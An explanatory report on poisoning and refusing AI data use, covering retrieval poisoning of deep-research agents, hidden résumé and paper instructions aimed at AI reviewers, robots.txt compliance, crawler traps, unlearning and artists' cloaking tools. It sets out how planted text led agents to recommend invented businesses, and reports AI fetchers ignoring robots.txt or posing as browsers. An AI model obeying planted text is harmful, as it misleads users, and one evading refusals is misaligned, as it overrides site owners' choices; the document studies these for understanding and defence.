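The researchers studied deep-research agents, programs that run many searches for one question and write a long report with references. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which used real Google results and wrote their reports with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The topics included restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a subscription. The researchers chose topics where people value one another's experience and a seller could profit from manipulation, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

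Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from platforms where the public can post or edit, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison. A false comment on such a page could therefore affect the answers to different questions.

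The researchers used a program to intercept search results on their way to the agent, so they put no false text on the live web. When a search returned a chosen page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the page's extract, which was usually about 25 words long. Otherwise, the agent received ordinary results.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, all runs | Report named it when the page was returned |
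|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The columns follow the formula; for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The middle column, 22% to 37%, is the better estimate of success because a person who posts a comment can't make a search engine return it. The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column, 38% to 51%. Altering three pages instead of one raised the middle column's range to 33% to 46%.

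In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the program added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads. The added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet the reports named the invention in 18% to 31% of all runs. One reason may be that a report on good restaurants can always list one more, while a false claim that a well-known restaurant has closed would contradict its reviews.

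Plausibility also mattered. When the altered page came up, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of its reports, and STORM did so in all of its reports. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and 0%. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never came up, probably because health authorities' sites filled the results. But the researchers also tried 460 questions based on Reddit posts about supplements with little evidence behind them, and in 10% of cases Co-STORM's report recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Any harm from acting on such a report would fall on the user, and the owner might never hear of it.

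This was a simulation with live search results. Zhang and colleagues did not test Google's and OpenAI's own research agents because they considered it unethical to publish false text that anyone could find, so they only counted those agents' references. Pages that the public can edit made up 12.1% of the references from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. This suggests that Google's agent is far more exposed to such pages, although an agent can also use a page without citing it. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current services use far more capable ones. Claude's answer about the hot dogs shows that services already differed in February.

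The researchers also did not study what happens to planted comments before a search engine finds them, or measure how many would survive. Moderators may delete a comment, and the index may take time to include the page or may later drop it.

### What owners and moderators can do

An owner could ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still count this as a loss, because the score barely reflects the missing first-hand advice and Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages.

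Automatic detectors of unnatural text were little more accurate than guessing, because the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary posts. Comparing finished reports didn't help either, because a report with one added recommendation looks like any other report on its subject. The researchers calculated that having a language model check every page retrieved from the editable sites would increase the number of model calls by only 7% to 11%. That seems manageable, but they didn't test how many planted sentences the check would catch.

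Catching planted posts then falls to the people who run the sites. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media, for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that a moderator can hardly distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one and can't forbid people to recommend restaurants. Moderators of Reddit's r/biohackers group banned all discussion of peptides, a class of substances that some people take as supplements, because sellers had flooded the group with disguised advertising. The ban left AI services with less bad text to draw on, but members could no longer discuss the topic there. Reddit replied that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask accounts it suspects of being automated to prove that a human runs them.

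### Why easy methods often have brief effects

Posting text takes almost no skill. Germain needed a website and 20 minutes, and the Reddit group's members needed only an account. Harold Triedman, another of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that the way to attack these systems "is usually so much dumber than you think it is".

The method is easy to use and easy to undo because the service reads whatever a page currently contains. The owner can block one page or correct one answer without retraining the model. An owner who finds a backdoor in a model's parameters may have to train the model further or go back to an older version. Poison Fountain's supporters hope to cause this kind of damage, which is harder to repair, but they first have to get their code into a training set.

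Publicity shortens the effect further. A prank works as a protest only if people hear about it, but then the owner hears about it too, and articles explaining the prank start to appear in the search results.

A false claim that attracts no attention can last much longer. Zhang and colleagues recall that AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke. They also mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade. A seller who wants an AI service to recommend a product has good reason to avoid attention, so retrieval poisoning suits covert advertising better than it suits efforts to pressure a model's owner.

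### AdNauseam: clicking on everything

The browser extension AdNauseam supplies false data continuously, so its effect doesn't depend on one page staying online. Daniel Howe, Mushon Zer-Aviv and Helen Nissenbaum launched it in 2014. It hides advertisements from the user and clicks on all of them in the background. Princeton CITP's *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”*, a post by one of the designers, says the extension aims to obscure the profiles that trackers build and to "inject doubt" into the business of surveillance-based advertising.

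Neither aim is achievable if Google recognises and discards the clicks, as it says it can. In January 2021, MIT Technology Review published the results of a test that involved Nissenbaum. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* attributes the article to the media scholar Lee McGuigan. The testers opened Google accounts both as advertisers and as publishers, who earn money when visitors click on ads on their pages. Volunteers and automated browsers then ran AdNauseam. One automated browser clicked on more than 900 Google ads in seven days. Google charged the advertiser accounts, credited the publisher accounts and eventually sent the testers a cheque for $100. Input reports that Google failed to filter out most of the clicks.

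Google objected that such a small experiment could not represent its methods for detecting false traffic. The objection is reasonable because a filter may miss one odd browser and still detect ten thousand that behave the same way. The test is also nearly six years old. A more basic problem is that it measured billing. Google can charge for a click without changing what it infers about the person who clicked, and the testers had no access to its profiles.

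When Google does count a click, the advertiser pays and Google keeps a share. ClickGuard, a company that sells protection against false clicks, gives the example of a tennis shop that pays repeatedly for clicks from one tennis fan who uses AdNauseam. The designers reply that their target is tracking without consent, not advertising in general. They later exempted sites that commit to respecting Do Not Track, a browser signal that the user does not want to be tracked.

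Google would lose money only if advertisers noticed that their ads had become less effective and paid less for them. If a click costs $1 and one genuine click in 50 leads to a sale, each sale costs a shop $50 in advertising. If a tenth of all clicks were false, that cost would rise to about $55.60, which a careful shop would notice. If one click in 10,000 were false, it would rise by only half a cent. Damaging the advertising business therefore takes very many users, and Google made them harder to recruit by banning the extension in 2017.

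A single user can still hope to blur her own profile. Howe and Nissenbaum, in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, note that people have also used obfuscation in web search, location tracking and private communication. In each case the false data have to resemble real data, or the tracker can remove them. AdNauseam is at a disadvantage because hardly anyone clicks on every ad. It can also click only on the ads a user receives, many of which trackers have already chosen to match her interests. If 40 of the 100 ads that a tennis fan sees are about tennis, clicking on all 100 makes her look interested in many things, but still mostly in tennis, and trackers can still learn as much as before from her searches and purchases.

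### Hidden instructions in job applications and research papers

Some people write messages to AI systems that will judge them. For example, a job applicant adds a sentence to her résumé, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI reader to rate her highly. Screening software copies all the text in the file, so the model receives the sentence together with the employer's instructions. Like an adversarial example, the sentence changes only the model's input, but writing it requires no computation.

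In October 2025, the New York Times reported an estimate by Greenhouse, a hiring platform, that 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of that year contained this trick. The staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. The two companies may be counting different things, since hidden text also includes lists of keywords, an older trick for getting past simple search software. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to review a paper favourably in 17 preprints from 14 institutions, a tiny number compared with the many thousands of preprints that researchers post every month.

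Janis Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether instructions hidden in a paper work on AI reviewers. In tests on papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference, simple instructions raised the share of favourable verdicts to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text, so authors had almost nothing to gain by cheating them. The evidence for job applications is mostly anecdotal. Some applicants say they got more interviews after adding hidden text, but they can't know what would have happened without it.

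Hidden text is fairly easy to detect, because software can compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page. The penalties can be worse than a poor rating. Some recruiters reject applicants when they find it, and at least one of the papers that Nikkei identified was withdrawn by its authors from the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference called the practice scientific misconduct and compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it.

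In 2026, the organisers of the same conference used the trick themselves, hiding instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers so that a review written by AI would contain particular phrases. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. The organisers could tell from the reviews they received whether their instructions had worked. A job applicant learns only the outcome, and after a rejection can't tell whether the software ignored the hidden sentence or a recruiter found it.

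## Measurements on the web: whether refusals are obeyed

Many people would rather withhold their data from a model owner than tamper with it. The table lists the ways to withhold data, roughly from weakest to strongest. Some are available only to whoever runs the website.

| Means of refusal | Who can use it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers | The site's operator | The crawler's operator chooses to obey |
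| Opt-out setting in an AI product | Any account holder | The product's owner applies it |
| Blocking by a network provider | The site's operator, through the provider | The provider recognises the crawler |
| Login or paywall | The site's operator | The crawler has no account |
| Legal request for deletion | The person the data are about, where a privacy law applies | The owner can find the data, and a regulator enforces the law |

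### How each kind of refusal works

robots.txt is a text file at a fixed address on a website. Two lines are enough to refuse GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. The internet standard that defines robots.txt states that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization" (quoted in Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*).

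These two lines don't block OpenAI's other crawlers. OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. A site can therefore refuse training and still appear in search answers. A site that refuses GPTBot can still end up in a training set, because the non-profit Common Crawl copies much of the web with its own crawler, CCBot, and gives the copies away. Shayne Longpre, who led a large audit of refusals in 2024, said in 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* that site owners can't go through hundreds or thousands of crawlers, so they mostly block OpenAI's and miss those of lesser-known companies.

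Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so someone who posts on a forum or an illustrator whose portfolio is on a large art platform can't use the file to refuse crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which combines a survey of professional artists with a count of robots.txt rules, found that most of the artists had never heard of the file. Many of the services that host artists' websites don't let them change it.

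Chatbots commonly have an opt-out setting that a user can turn on by herself to keep her conversations out of training. It applies to what she types from then on, and she can't check that the owner applies it. It doesn't affect a forum post that a crawler has already copied.

Network blocking doesn't need the crawler's cooperation. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, receives each request before the website does and can answer a refused crawler with an error. Lee and Becker report in *Your site, your rules* that since July 2026 even customers with free accounts have been able to separately block bots that index for search, bots that act for a user, and bots that collect training data. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser can still get through until Cloudflare recognises it.

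Googlebot was the hardest case, because site owners who blocked it to avoid AI training would also have disappeared from Google Search. In July, Cloudflare announced that it would block such mixed-purpose crawlers wherever a customer had blocked training. It softened this policy in August. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), a mixed-purpose crawler keeps its access for search if its operator obeys no-training requests, lets sites opt out of AI summaries, reports which pages it made available for training, and shows publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's search results. By 15 September, Cloudflare had announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple honoured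 training opt-outs, while Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt.

Regulators can also get such terms from Google, though a single website would have little hope of doing so. On 3 June 2026, the UK's competition authority imposed a conduct requirement on Google, and a control that lets sites leave Google's AI summaries became available the same day. The control covers only whole domains so far, but Google is due to offer it for individual pages in March 2027.

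A login or paywall keeps out any crawler without an account, but it also keeps out casual readers and search engines. It does not protect a platform's members from the platform itself, which may train on their posts or license them to others.

### How much of the web has refused

Longpre's audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined the websites behind three large collections of training text. It counted text as restricted if the site's robots.txt completely refused the crawler of at least one of the main AI developers or archives. In one year, the restricted share of C4, a widely used collection, rose to about 5% of all text and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These figures overstate what any single developer lost, because one refused crawler was enough for text to count as restricted. Terms of service that limit crawling covered 45% of C4.

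Later counts vary widely with the kind of site. In a study by the marketing company BuzzStream, reported by Search Engine Journal, 75% of the most visited news sites in the US and the UK refused CCBot and 62% refused GPTBot. On 7 October 2026, Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 young software and finance companies, which want chatbots to mention them. Of these, 18 (3.2%) refused at least one training crawler, 3 refused an AI search crawler, and 82% named no AI crawler.

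Counts of popular sites in general fall in between, but they disagree. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* cites a count in which 35.7% of the top 1,000 sites blocked GPTBot in August 2024. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 had any rule for GPTBot in July 2025, including rules that let it in. Refusals may have dropped, but more likely the two counts used different lists of sites or different methods.

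Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* reports that nearly 40% of 11,100 landing pages effectively block AI crawlers. 12.7% block them by name, and another 27.2% reportedly refuse all bots. The second figure is hard to believe, because *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found a rule closing the whole site to every crawler on fewer than 2% of the popular sites it followed, and Mehri and colleagues found no site with a general block that also shut out Google and Bing. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, may have counted sites that close only some of their pages.

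In the newest count, 12.8% of the robots.txt files scanned by Cloudflare's Radar service disallowed GPTBot on 5 October 2026 and 21.5% did on 30 November, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report*. The rise may be due to a Cloudflare feature from late August that automatically writes customers' blocking choices into robots.txt and is switched on for new customers. If so, part of the rise reflects earlier decisions that only now appear in the files.

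Some publishers also use refusals to bargain with AI companies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, that allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused others, and attributes such exceptions to licensing agreements.

### Whether crawlers obey

TollBit, a company that sells tools that publishers use to monitor and charge bots, has published the longest series of measurements. The first two figures below come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, and the third comes from a Digiday report.

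| Period | Share of AI bot requests that went to refused pages |
|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 3.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 13.3% |
| October–December 2025 | 30% (ChatGPT-User: 42%) |

The measure rises when sites refuse more pages as well as when crawlers obey less, so this increase may not be a collapse in obedience. Suppose a crawler ignores robots.txt completely. If sites refuse it 5% of the pages it wants, its score is 5%. If they refuse it 30% a year later, its score is 30%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The series does show that a large and growing number of refusals have no effect.

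PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reports that in TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused them by name. The overall rate of 15% covers only bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions, so it can't be compared with the earlier figures. A bot that few sites name will have few violations, and only 9% of European sites refused Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

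Many of these cases follow from the owners' stated policies. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity says the same about its own fetcher. Google says its equivalent generally ignores the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the wording about compliance from its description of ChatGPT-User, so a site owner who refuses that bot in robots.txt can no longer cite a promise that it will obey.

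Experiments give cleaner evidence, since researchers can change the robots.txt file on their own servers and watch how the same bots react. Mehri and colleagues cite one such study, in which compliance differed between kinds of bot and fell as the rules got stricter. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that most crawlers run by large companies obeyed the file, while most of those that fetch pages for AI assistants did not, so robots.txt is more useful against training than against retrieval. But a server log records only who fetched a page and under which name, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a model's owner trained on a copy from Common Crawl or from another site that reposted the text.

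Some crawlers also hide their names. In 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that refused all bots and then asked the AI search service Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the refused pages, and Cloudflare traced the visits to undeclared crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account.

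Network-level blocking of AI bots is growing. In November 2026, 13% of the AI-bot requests that Cloudflare recorded received the error code for a forbidden page, up from 5.9% in January. This figure excludes disguised crawlers because Cloudflare counts only the bots it recognises.

### Crawler traps

A site operator can also waste the time and resources of crawlers that disobey. Nepenthes, a free program that a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025, generates an endless maze of pages that link only to more generated pages. It sends each page slowly to keep the crawler occupied, and can fill the pages with random text that would be useless or harmful in training. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which adds hidden links from a customer's pages to AI-written pages of true but irrelevant scientific facts. Hardly any human visitor would follow several of these links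 in a row, so Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify crawlers it didn't know about.

No one is known to have measured either trap's effect on a trained model. The developer of Nepenthes told the technology site Ars Technica that the trap had caught all the major crawlers and that only OpenAI's had escaped, but nobody seems to have checked this independently.

By a rough calculation, a crawler trap burdens the site more than the crawler's owner. A trapped crawler that requests one 10-kilobyte page every second fetches 86,400 pages a day and uses about 26 gigabytes of the site's bandwidth a month. A ten-second delay per page cuts that to 2.6 gigabytes, which most sites can handle. For an owner who collects a billion pages a day, 86,400 wasted pages are less than a hundredth of 1%. Thousands of sites would have to run traps to slow such an owner noticeably, and a simple limit on the number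 of pages per site would defeat most of the traps.

Nepenthes also requires users to control a server and have some skill in running it. Its developer warns that the software can't distinguish search engines from AI crawlers, so a site that uses it carelessly may disappear from search results. Customers need only turn on AI Labyrinth in their settings, and Cloudflare generates the pages.

### What happens to a deletion request

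Suppose the woman from the bicycle forum asks three companies to delete her data. Her request to the face-recognition company can succeed completely, because once the company deletes her photograph and the list of numbers stored with it, the system can no longer name her. Keeping her out of the system is harder, because the company's crawler may find another picture of her next week. To recognise and discard that picture, the company would have to keep a record of her face.

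The AI search service can remove her forum answer from its index, and its chatbot will stop quoting it.

The language-model developer has the hardest job. It must first find the post, which may carry only a username, and any copies on other sites. It can then delete the stored text and add the address to a list of pages to skip. If it found every copy, the next model it trains from scratch will not be trained on her post. Models already in use keep whatever they learned from it, as do models that other developers trained on the same public collection. The developer can add a filter that stops its chatbot from repeating the post or mentioning her name, but this changes only the chatbot's output.

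### Retraining and unlearning

Exact unlearning means producing the model that the owner would have had without the deleted record. The certain way to do this is to retrain from scratch, which no owner of a large language model will do for one forum post. Owners can instead collect deletion requests and apply them all when they train their next model, so a request usually takes months or years to have any effect.

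*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster way to delete data exactly. The owner splits the training data into parts (shards), trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by a vote. Each record influences only one model, so the owner retrains only that model when a record is deleted. The owner can save more time by training on each shard in slices and keeping a copy of the model after every slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy made before the record was added. In the paper's tests, this method was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining for shopping records and 2.5 times as fast for pictures of house numbers.

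The advantage shrinks quickly when many people ask at once. If r requests fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is:

1 − (1 − 1/K)^r

With 20 shards, one request means retraining 5% of the system, 20 requests mean retraining 64%, and 100 mean retraining 99%. Sharding also weakens each model, since it is trained on only a fraction of the data. That is tolerable for classifying images but a serious problem for language models, whose abilities depend on training a single network on as much text as possible.

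Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common method trains it to do badly on the deleted text while doing well on the rest:

minimise (loss on retained text) − λ × (loss on deleted text)

The number λ sets how strongly the owner trains the model to unlearn the text. If λ is too small, the model still retains the text, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything.

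Several tests suggest that unlearning mostly hides information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities. These models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding their parameters to 4 bits each, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often erased the change. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

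These tests used small open models, and newer methods may do better. The problem matters most when an owner publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then round or retrain them. If the model stays on the owner's servers, suppressing the text may be enough to protect a person's privacy from ordinary users, but it would not help someone who wants the owner to stop benefiting from her work.

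### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to delete the entire model. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021, it ordered a company to delete face-recognition models trained on customers' photos. In 2022, it required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent, and in 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models and the pictures used to develop them. In Europe, the board of national data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that an authority could order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

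Such an order needs no unlearning method, and it takes away what the company gained. But these American cases concerned specialised systems, and the regulator acted because of deception, unfair practices or violations of children's privacy, not because one person had asked for deletion. A regulator would probably hesitate much longer before ordering the deletion of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. An individual can file a complaint, but the regulator decides whether and when to act.

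### What refusing costs the refuser

Site owners who refuse AI crawlers risk losing readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which began refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt at different times. They compared the change in each site's weekly visits after it blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked by then. Blocking was followed by a loss of about 7% of visits within six weeks.

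Three sources of traffic data, including a panel of human web users, gave similar estimates, so missing bot visits are unlikely to explain the whole loss. But the estimates are imprecise. In the most precise one, the loss could be anywhere from under 1% to 13%, and the estimate from the human panel was not statistically significant. After about 20 weeks, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 23.1% of monthly visits, a figure that trade publications still repeat.

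The cause of the fall in visits is also uncertain. Refusing a training crawler can't change what a chatbot learned months before, and AI services sent publishers few visitors before the study period ended in May 2024. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the newspapers that refused crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. That is plausible, but they measured only visits, so they couldn't check whether chatbots mentioned those newspapers less.

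Smaller sites may lose no traffic by blocking AI bots. Zhao and Berman found no drop among news sites ranked 101st to 500th, though traffic figures for such sites are less reliable. Playwire's *The Real Cost of Blocking AI* reports that Raptive, an advertising company with more than 6,000 publisher sites, saw no significant difference in traffic between sites that blocked the bots and sites that didn't, from June 2024 to May 2025. Both results come from a time when fewer people got their news from AI answers than do now.

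Sites that refuse search crawlers may also disappear from AI answers. OpenAI states that a site that refuses OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except possibly as a plain link. Other owners' services may still cite a site that refuses. *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026) analysed 31 million citations in AI answers and found that blocking had no effect on Grok, DeepSeek or Google's AI Overviews, which together supplied about half of the citations of news sites. The study was done before Google's new opt-out was widely available, and it comes from Goodie, a company that works on visibility in AI answers. Sites that disappear from AI answers may lose few visitors. Cloudflare's figures, reported by PPC Land, range from 118 to nearly 50,000 pages crawled for every visitor an AI company sent back.

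When AI owners obey refusals, readers who have no part in the dispute can get worse answers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, against 9% of sites known for misinformation. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, points out that if owners obey these refusals, AI answers will draw less on high-quality sources.

Archives lose material because AI developers take data from them. Sites that refuse CCBot to stay out of training sets also drop out of Common Crawl, which many researchers use for other purposes. In August 2025, Reddit limited the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, to copying its front page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. Future historians will have a thinner record of those discussions. Researchers who study refusals will also have less evidence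 when archives shrink. Zhao and Berman used archived copies of each newspaper's robots.txt file to date its decision to block crawlers, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* relied on Common Crawl for the same purpose.

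## Surveys and campaign records: who takes part and what owners concede

Counts of robots.txt files show what site operators have done, but not how many other people object to a company's use of their data, how many of those people act, or whether the company gives way. Surveys and records of past campaigns provide some evidence on these questions.

### Protest among web users

For *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2019) surveyed American adults about five companies: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Survey firms supplied samples meant to represent US web users, with 463 people in 2017 and 398 in 2019. In 2019, the researchers asked whether respondents were boycotting each company, meaning that they had stopped or changed their use of its products because they disapproved of its values or actions.

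In 2019, 30% were protesting against at least one of the companies, with a margin of error of about five points. Another 19% were not protesting but wanted to. In 2017, 9% had been protesting, but that questionnaire counted only people who had stopped using a product or used it much less, so the difference in wording may explain part of the rise.

The survey also recorded protesters' tactics, counting each one once per person and company. Protesters reported completely stopping their use of a service 93 times. Among people who kept using a service, 41 answers mentioned ad blockers, 27 fake accounts or false data, 24 private browsing and 18 anti-tracking tools. Ad blockers mainly cost a company advertising income. Only fake accounts and false data resemble data poisoning, so at most 27 of the 398 people, or 7%, did anything like it.

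Li and colleagues note that a simulated strike or boycott by 30% of users made a recommender worse for everyone else, and conclude that protesters are probably already having this effect. That is doubtful, because the 30% who actually protested were spread over five companies. Facebook, the most common target, had 18% and Google only 5%. Many protesters also kept using the service and supplying data.

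People who wanted to protest but didn't most often cited the lack of an alternative product. Active protesters, most of whom were protesting against Facebook, complained mainly of losing touch with other people. *Democratizing Power in Tech* (Li, 2022) describes a browser extension meant to make protest easier by connecting participants and automating actions such as avoiding a website. The lack of replacements for the boycotted sites was again an obstacle.

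### What artists say and what they do

Artists have a more specific complaint and tools made for them, but survey estimates of how many use those tools vary widely. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 83% of 203 artists had taken some action over AI-generated art, and 71% of those (about 120 people, or 59% of the sample) used Glaze. Others posted less, posted at lower resolution, or moved from Instagram to Cara, a platform for artists that bans AI pictures.

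In a survey of 45 artists reported in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025), two thirds did nothing to protect their pictures online, and most of the others added only a watermark or a signature. Four used Glaze and two used Nightshade.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The first survey circulated in professional artists' social groups, and two of its authors, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, had also built Glaze. The second went to students at the University of Latvia and to other artists, many of them hobbyists with less income to lose. Neither survey used a random sample, so the share of all artists who use a cloak is unknown.

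There is clearer evidence that fewer artists block AI crawlers than say they would. In the first survey, 97% of the artists wanted a way to block them, and 93% said they were very likely to use one. The researchers also examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. Squarespace, a website-building service, offers a single button that refuses AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had switched it on. None of the artists using the paid version of Wix had edited robots.txt, although they could. Carbonmade refuses two AI crawlers by default, and all the artists' sites there refused them.

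The survey did not cover the owners of these websites, so the figures don't measure how many individuals failed to do what they had promised. Still, a default setting had far more effect than a button. The researchers attribute the gap to ignorance and poor design, since 59% of the surveyed artists had never heard of robots.txt and the Squarespace button doesn't explain which crawlers it refuses. Even among the 38 artists who had a website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

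Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026 and verified most of them through portfolios or similar evidence. Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong views.

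For these artists, refusal mostly meant not using AI products. One had given up Adobe's programs for fear that a client's work would end up in a training set, and another had stopped updating Photoshop. A software company can lose customers this way, but it doesn't remove pictures that are already online. Few had an organisation through which to do more. Only 12% belonged to a union, although 38% worked in an industry that had one.

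### What the download figures show

Glaze and Nightshade had together reached almost nine million downloads by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. This shows that the tools are well known and that many people wanted to try them, but downloads don't measure how many people use them. An artist who installed Glaze in 2023 and then downloaded each new version could count several times, and someone whose computer couldn't run the program also counts. The figure may also leave out artists who use WebGlaze, or Glaze through Cara, because they don't need to download anything.

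The number of downloads does not show how many pictures artists altered, whether those pictures reached a training set, or whether the owner's filter removed them. The nine million downloads may therefore have had a large effect on image generators or no effect.

Most of the downloads seem to be of Glaze. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports almost seven million Glaze downloads, which would leave roughly two million for Nightshade if that count and the combined total date from about the same time. Glaze is the older program and is meant to protect the person who uses it.

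### Running a tool and checking its effect

Januseva and Zarina recorded in unusual detail what it takes to use and test these tools. They started with 20 drawings by one of them. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, Glaze took two to three hours per picture, or 40 to 60 hours for the set, and Nightshade took an hour per picture. Glaze's makers had reported only minutes per picture for its first version. The desktop program for Mist, the third tool, failed with errors the researchers couldn't fix. They then had to repair the list of required software for an online version, which took about two and a half minutes per picture.

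Besides the patience to wait three hours, a user needs technical skill to find out whether the tool worked. The researchers trained eight small image models, one on the original drawings and seven on protected versions, and each took about half an hour. They had to replace a training script that failed and adjust the settings until the imitations looked right. Then 71 people, including the 45 artists, rated how closely the imitations resembled the original drawings. The table gives their ratings for six of the models, alongside an image-recognition network's scores for the same comparison.

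| Protection | Similarity, rated by people | Similarity, computed | Respondents who would accept the visible changes and level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 97% | – |
| Glaze, default | 51% | 96% | 38% |
| Glaze, high | 28% | 95% | 61% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 98% | 45% |
| Mist, default | 17% | 89% | 79% |
| Mist, high | 9% | 74% | 49% |

Lower similarity means better protection. An artist who relied on the computed score would conclude that Glaze did almost nothing even at its high setting, but people judged those imitations only about half as close as the unprotected ones, so she would need human judges as well as a trained model. The results cover one person's drawings and one old version of Stable Diffusion, and the test was unfair to Nightshade, which isn't designed to prevent imitation. The researchers also didn't try to remove the perturbations, which Hönig and colleagues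 had done successfully with Mist. Of the artists, 82% would have accepted the default version of Mist, but none had ever used it.

Social platforms often shrink and compress a picture after the artist uploads it, so a test of the original file may not show how well the published copy is protected. Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025), in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, imitated four historical artists and asked 90 people to choose the pictures that best represented each artist's style. Participants chose 57% of the imitations based on unprotected pictures and 27% of those based on pictures with Glaze at its highest setting. After common kinds of image processing, including some that platforms apply automatically, the figure for Glaze rose to between 38% and 46%, a loss of up to about 60% of the protection.

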